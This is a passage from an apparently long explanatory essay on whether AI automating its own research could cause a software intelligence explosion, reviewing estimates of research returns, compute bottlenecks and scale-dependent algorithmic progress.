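The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting level.

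Chalmers thinks gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in ability can have very large effects on what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is weaker than it seems, because several other groups were designing computers in the same years and Turing built on the work of many mathematicians. It also compares only people, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues above the human range. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on this thesis.

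The explosions in speed and intelligence would strengthen each other. In one of Chalmers's examples, each generation takes two years of researchers' time and is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. A hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 98 years without the increase in speed, but less than four years with it. By then the machines would have to run about 560 trillion times as fast as at the start.

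The example doesn't depend much on that absurd speed. If speed stopped rising at 1,024 times the starting level, the remaining 39 generations would take 17 hours each, and the whole process would finish less than a month after the four years were up. A much bigger weakness is that the example requires AIs to design, build and test a new generation in 17 hours, 39 times in a row.

Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would probably be a decision by people, or by the machines themselves, not to continue. He considered diminishing returns a less likely obstacle.

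### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* says that any singularity hypothesis has to specify a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Computing speed is easy to specify as a quantity, but intelligence is so hard to specify that the same progress can look steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending on how it is measured.

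The problem appears even in chess, which has an unusually good scale. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of about 120 points doubles those odds. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 points a year, its rating rises steadily while its odds of beating that opponent roughly double each year.

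| Years | Rating lead | Expected score | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 240 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 360 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 480 | 94% | 16 to 1 |

The program's rating rises linearly, its odds double every year, and its expected score is levelling off just below 100%. All three columns describe the same games, so whether the program becomes "twice as good" each year depends on the measure.

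Ord shows that if a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date, its logarithm does too, so this kind of singularity appears on both scales. But it can disappear on a scale that has a maximum. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making any, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord compares METR's time horizon to measures like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI never failed at the kind of task METR sets, but it might still be poor at other things or need far too much computing to do them.

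Chalmers saw that the argument could fail if intelligence were measured on a logarithmic scale, and offered a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If AI programmers can write still better AI programmers, programming ability explodes and the related abilities rise too.

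It is unclear which other abilities would improve too. Chalmers thought scientific ability was more likely to improve than, say, the capacity to be happy. Present AI gives some reason to doubt that even research ability would keep up, because METR and OpenAI found that agents which write code very well are much worse at open-ended research decisions. Rapid gains in programming could produce a machine that writes superb code but is poor at judging which code is worth writing. But better programmers might also find ways to train better judgement, and Chalmers's argument requires only that indirect link.

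### Felten's case for ordinary growth

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs had gained Elo points at a nearly steady rate for more than 30 years, even though their computing power and algorithmic efficiency had grown exponentially. If designing intelligent machines is like playing chess, enormous increases in a machine's intelligence would bring only modest gains in its ability to design the next one. Felten considered this very plausible, given what computer scientists know about how much extra computing hard problems need.

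In the case he describes, intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, for example, a machine of intelligence 100 improves by 2 points a year, and a machine of intelligence 10,000 improves by only 4. Each doubling then takes nearly twice as long as the one before, so there is no intelligence explosion.

Felten's conclusion depends on his choice of Elo as the natural measure of chess skill. If skill is measured by winning odds instead, exponential inputs produced exponential results. Settling the matter would require knowing how a machine's lead in design ability changes the calendar time that the next improvement takes, and chess ratings do not measure that.

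He also started from exponential growth because he had already argued that the growth rate could not become infinite. But a finite growth rate does not imply exponential growth. Moravec's logarithmic law grows faster than any exponential and stays finite at every date, and even a law with a singularity can describe growth well until some limit takes effect.

Felten also argued that an explosion in AI ability, whatever scale is used to measure it, could have much smaller effects on the world outside. He observed that computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades without changing the basic nature of human life. His explanation was that people have to find ways to turn computing into things they value, such as health, and that each further doubling helps less.

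Yudkowsky agreed that proponents needed better evidence than an analogy. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the central question as one of returns on investment. If a mind puts effort into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it gain, and can it reinvest that thinking for a similar gain? He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which known facts would prove it wrong.

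Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is human evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. Our ancestors' brains kept growing, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that extra brain tissue became more valuable, probably because evolution had improved how brains were wired. He argues that this record doesn't fit with steeply falling returns on intelligence. The inference is reasonable about survival, but larger brains may have been useful for hunting, language or social life. Being better at those things is different from being able to design a better brain, which none of our ancestors ever did.

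Readers of the paper raised Felten's worry about hard problems several years before he did. One wanted more attention to which problems a given amount of computing can solve, citing protein folding as one that may be extremely hard in its general form. Others answered that proteins fold anyway, because nature uses the ones that fold easily, and that an AI could also settle for good solutions instead of perfect ones. AlphaFold's later predictions fit that answer, because they show that a program can do very useful work on such a problem without solving its hardest cases. They don't show how much that work would help in building the next program.

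## Diminishing returns and the pace of successive doublings

When AI does its own research, each doubling comes faster than the last only if it takes less than twice as much work. Felten and Yudkowsky disagreed about how steeply the work grows, but neither had a measurement. Economists have estimated this growth for chips, crops and whole economies, and several researchers have now applied the same methods to AI software.

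In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps speeding up through better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, they call it a "fizzle".

### The Jones model

To tell the two cases apart, researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of an economy's productivity. More researchers make a field advance faster, though they partly duplicate one another's work. They also find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. For AI software, the equation is

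dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. Dividing both sides by A makes β easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, a team of fixed size that improves its software's efficiency by 20% a year will manage only 10% a year after efficiency has doubled, and 5% after it has doubled again.

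Now suppose AI replaces the human researchers and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The doublings speed up only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Growth is then singular. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

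The table shows some examples in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 89% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 119% | 25 years |

The top row is Yudkowsky's classic sequence. It requires β to be 0, which means that ideas never get harder to find as more are found. At r = 1.2, the doubling time takes six doublings to halve. It would be hard to tell early on whether r was above or below 1, because the first three doublings take 2.7 years at r = 1.2 and 3.6 years at r = 0.8, and the two paths move far apart only later.

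The ratio r can also be defined without assuming that AI does the research, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that effort is counted cumulatively because technology builds on all earlier work, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100. Their historical example of r above 1 is the human population. More people could farm more land, and they also invented better ways to farm. Starting from 200 million people, successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

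The letter r can mean different things in different papers. With AI doing the research, dA/dt is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, the same kind of exponent as in Moravec's growth laws. A paper that calls this exponent r is reporting a different quantity from the r used here. Both cross 1 at the same point, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. The difference can easily go unnoticed when the two values are close. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which makes both quantities round to 1.39.

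### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied a range of industries, products and firms and found that in all of them research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version concluded that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

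Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and colleagues' value of r for the American economy as a whole is about 0.32. Epoch got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce the result. If r were 0.32 for AI software and λ were 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

But ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1, as they did for chips. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so r would be almost 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates from Davidson's earlier work, which compares research spending with the price of computing. They put r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though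 both may be somewhat too high. Diminishing returns are therefore no argument against an explosion until someone measures how steep they are in AI software.

### Measuring r in software

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to the leading AI companies. Since late 2022, their research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold a year. As continuous growth rates these are 0.86 and 0.92, so r is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 times needed to sustain the pace.

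The result depends heavily on the figure for efficiency. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Used separately, they would give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate excludes improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training, though these made up most of the progress between 2012 and 2023. New improvements of this kind might become rarer if the stock of chips stopped growing, so the low estimate deserves some weight. Tadepalli finds that r for efficiency exceeds 1 in 56% of simulated cases, and that better data on efficiency would do more to settle the question than better data on everything else in the model.

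The best records come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Erdil and colleagues converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, which avoids having to define "twice as good at chess". They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their central estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

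For most other software, nobody has a month-by-month record of progress, so Erdil and colleagues used a single average growth rate for each field and a count of the people who published in it. They started from a wide range of possible values and used that one data point to narrow it. Eth and Davidson list the central results as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All four exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant margin, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the data are better. The image-recognition figure is also based on the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

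Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, using counts of published papers to measure research effort. They found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these estimates, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1.

### Adjusting the estimates for an AI workforce

Historical data on efficiency leave out much of what a software intelligence explosion would involve, such as software improvements that make AI more capable. An AI with better ideas may be worth several ordinary copies, so Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. With this and other gains included, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, mainly because past software research benefited from a growing supply of chips for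 experiments.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, goes through the adjustments one by one.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Add the gain in capability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after a model's main training | 4 |
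| Hold the compute for experiments fixed | 3 |
| Remove easy gains that came from working on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value comes from a direct estimate of r, and most of the steps involve considerable judgement. The factor of 2 in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The same steps end at about 1.0, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, if the factor is 1.7, and at about 1.5 if it is 2.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

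Their r also differs slightly from the one defined above. They multiply λ/β by one half, their estimate of the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments. Without this factor, their central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 would give r = 2.4. The table below lists the main estimates, whose ranges are not all of the same statistical kind.

| Source | What it covers | Central r | Range |
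|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | American economy | 0.32 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess software | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with fixed chips | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software with fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

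*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what Ho and Whitfill's values would mean. If AI did all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. With the illustrative values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress reaches ten times its original speed after eight or nine doublings.

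Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that software is already doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. If r is 0.7 and the AIs do not duplicate one another's work, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they compare very roughly with the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Leaving aside any human decision to slow it down, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, rising to about 75% if AI also designs better chips.

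### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Since r determines only whether the doublings speed up, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how much progress would occur in a year. It starts with a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the number of chips stays fixed. They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random each time.

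| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour (λ × labour's share of progress) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because AIs working side by side duplicate some work and must share chips for experiments. A simple version of the model gives a 15-fold speed-up, combining a 2.8-fold gain from the number of AIs with a 5.5-fold gain from their speed. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a software speed-up of about 10-fold when they considered the overall speed-up, and 28-fold when they considered each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have made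 the easiest improvements.

In about 60% of runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. About 40% of runs reach three years of progress within four months, and about 10% reach ten. A year of progress means the combined gains that better software and more compute have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

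The one-year results depend little on r. If software progress jumped at the start and then continued at a constant pace, a sixfold jump would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold jump would be enough for ten. About 60% of the assumed speed-ups are above sixfold and 17% are above twentyfold, close to the simulation's results. At the middle values, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. Then r declines as software approaches its assumed ceiling, and progress slows. A reader who doubts the initial speed-up therefore has reason to doubt the 60% result, whatever the value of r.

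Acceleration matters much more for the most extreme outcomes. With a constant pace, about 21% of runs would fit three years of progress into four months, and none would fit ten years. In the simulation, roughly twice as many runs fit three years and 10% fit ten, because in some runs r is high and the ceiling is far away.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in its specific numbers. The distance to the ceiling involves the most guesswork. The model does not describe how AI would actually improve software, and it assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much ability as it has in the past. It also leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review. But it cautiously holds the number of chips fixed, when companies would probably keep buying them. A variant in which automation arrives gradually gives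 broadly the same results. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

### Weak data and possible experiments

Ho and Whitfill think the estimates of r, including their own, rest on poor data. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections (shortcuts between layers of a network), which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting a company's own staff and chips leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so this omission may make r look too low.

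The choice between these measures can move r from above 1 to below it. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022 show spending on compute growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96, roughly half the 1.89 they get from counting papers. They also calculate that holding experimental compute fixed could cut all their estimates of r to a third of their value, putting every one below 1.

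Erdil and colleagues describe a more basic difficulty. In many fields, no available measure of research effort explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Bloom and colleagues ran into a related problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They did not know how to add up the research behind inventions as different as electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, all of which contributed to the fall.

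Even perfect data would leave doubts about the equation. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, which implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Some fitted values of λ are also above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts.

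Ord's objection to models that count only the number of AIs also applies to many of these estimates. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might achieve very little. Smarter AIs could raise the returns to research well above the estimates. But progress measured by intelligence instead of efficiency might turn out to have been much slower, which would lower r.

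Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace some of these guesses. One would separate the contribution of better training data from that of better algorithms. If most progress has come from data, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They admit that tests at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

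*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a forum post, agrees that the data and models are flawed but doubts that experiments will settle the matter soon. Experiments in the next year or two would probably have to use AI that can automate only part of the research. Such AI would run into diminishing returns on the tasks it can do, and the results could be a poor guide to AI that can automate all of it.

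AI companies already have some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues note that better estimates of r require knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report these figures.

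## Research bottlenecks: scarce compute and tasks AI cannot do

Most estimates of r treat AI research as a single quantity of effort, but someone has to think of an idea, write a program to test it, run the program on chips and judge the result. AI may soon supply some of what these steps require in enormous amounts and the rest hardly at all. How much progress could speed up then depends on whether the plentiful inputs can make up for the scarce ones.

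### Substitutes and complements

A courier company that is short of vans can hire cyclists, because vans and cyclists are substitutes. Vans and drivers are complements, because extra vans deliver nothing without extra drivers. Many pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, so economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like vans and drivers. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If two complements are both essential, increasing one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling.

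Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies a standard formula for such cases to AI research. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the amount of thinking, both starting at 1. Then

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so complements have a negative ρ. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

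| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | no limit |

Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow again once it neared that limit.

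### What four AI companies bought

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected data on staff numbers, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024.

They look at how companies respond when compute gets cheaper relative to staff. Suppose compute's relative price halves. If σ is 2, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use four times as much compute per employee, so compute will take a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share will fall.

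Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes.

But a useful experiment may need more compute as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The same shift in spending then suggests that companies were paying more for experiments they could not do without. This estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically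 indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have different consequences if AI takes over the research while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas would get easier to find over time. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

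Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. If raw compute were the correct input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. However, the version based on large experiments uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

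*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This ratio is uncertain.

The raw-compute estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just within the range for complements, if better algorithms count as a further cut in the price of compute. Randomised experiments would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

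### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are of much use. An earlier study found that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where this gain came from. They replaced the improvements in a small modern model one at a time with older methods and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the actual improvement was only 7.9-fold.

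Much more of the gain appears in larger models. Nearly all language models now use transformers, which process many words at once, whereas LSTMs read text one word at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues raised the performance target, which required more compute, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated the trend to 2023 training budgets.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Grows with scale? |
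|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | yes |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

A 3,360-fold gain is nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of them come from the two changes that depend on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain took eleven years, or only about 9% a year.

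Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern design with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The apparent growth would stop if the company stopped adding compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. They suppose that capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T as well raises it to 40,000. In this case, an AI with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress, even if it kept inventing better algorithms.

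Finding better algorithms may also require large-scale experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A change that helps a small model only modestly, or even makes it worse, might turn out to be as important as the transformer at large scale, and researchers would need a large training run to find out.

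It is unclear how reliable these results are. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Their study also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and they did not test improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress. It also argues that some forecasts of an explosion underestimated software progress and ignored its dependence on scale. Correcting the first error would make an explosion more likely, while correcting the second would make it less likely.

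The historical pattern may be less relevant if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, companies looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms suited to that stock, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, AI researchers could make rapid progress without more chips, but nobody has yet tested whether enough such algorithms exist.

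### Making more of the same chips

Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the amount of thinking during a software intelligence explosion.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models count, and better algorithms don't let the world run more of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If a shortage of these experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

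Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. If most of the measured progress came from using two improvements at ever larger scale, that progress would have continued even as new improvements became harder to find.

Davidson also expects AIs to get more out of each experiment than human researchers do. They could design experiments better, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. In a survey he cites, eight people who work on AI research guessed how much faster a company's progress would be if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Economists' estimates of ρ cannot capture such gains, because they compare different numbers of workers, not workers of different ability. But the survey figure is only a guess, and it compares human researchers with each other, not with AIs.

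The economists' figures have other weaknesses as evidence about AI. They often come from settings where the ratio of workers to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply the thinking available for research by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms gradually redesign their work around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AIs might redesign their work in days or weeks. They would need only one route to better AI that uses little compute, such as improved training data or better tools for existing models.

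He concludes from these arguments and from conversations with AI researchers that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says the exact value makes little difference early in an explosion. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up progress about 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0, which is already a threefold difference.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Reaching that threshold is much harder than merely speeding up progress.

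Knowing how well results from small models predict results in large ones would resolve much of the disagreement. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible.

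### Work that still needs people

More chips would not help with tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, training still needs half the original compute, so overall efficiency can at most double.

In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. This was one narrow task, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that buying more AI labour doesn't always replace the people who find the harder improvements.

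The Jones model cannot represent this problem, because in it enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them limits overall research progress.

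If the number of human researchers is fixed and AI labour is unlimited, research capacity can rise at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. (In Whitfill and Wu's work, σ measured how easily compute and researchers could substitute for each other.) Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, meaning that no task can substitute for another. Research can then speed up at most tenfold. All the people can move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and do ten times as much of it as before, but research as a whole can't go faster than that tenth.

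At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human judgement by doing far more of the automated work. For instance, it could test a thousand ideas instead of having a person pick the best ten. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the two limits rise to 100-fold and about 130,000-fold.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Unlimited AI labour is also unrealistic. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 100,000 more. The table shows the laboratory's research capacity, measured in human researchers, if no task can substitute for another.

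| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips equal to 100,000 researchers | Chips equal to 200,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 101,000 | 201,000 |

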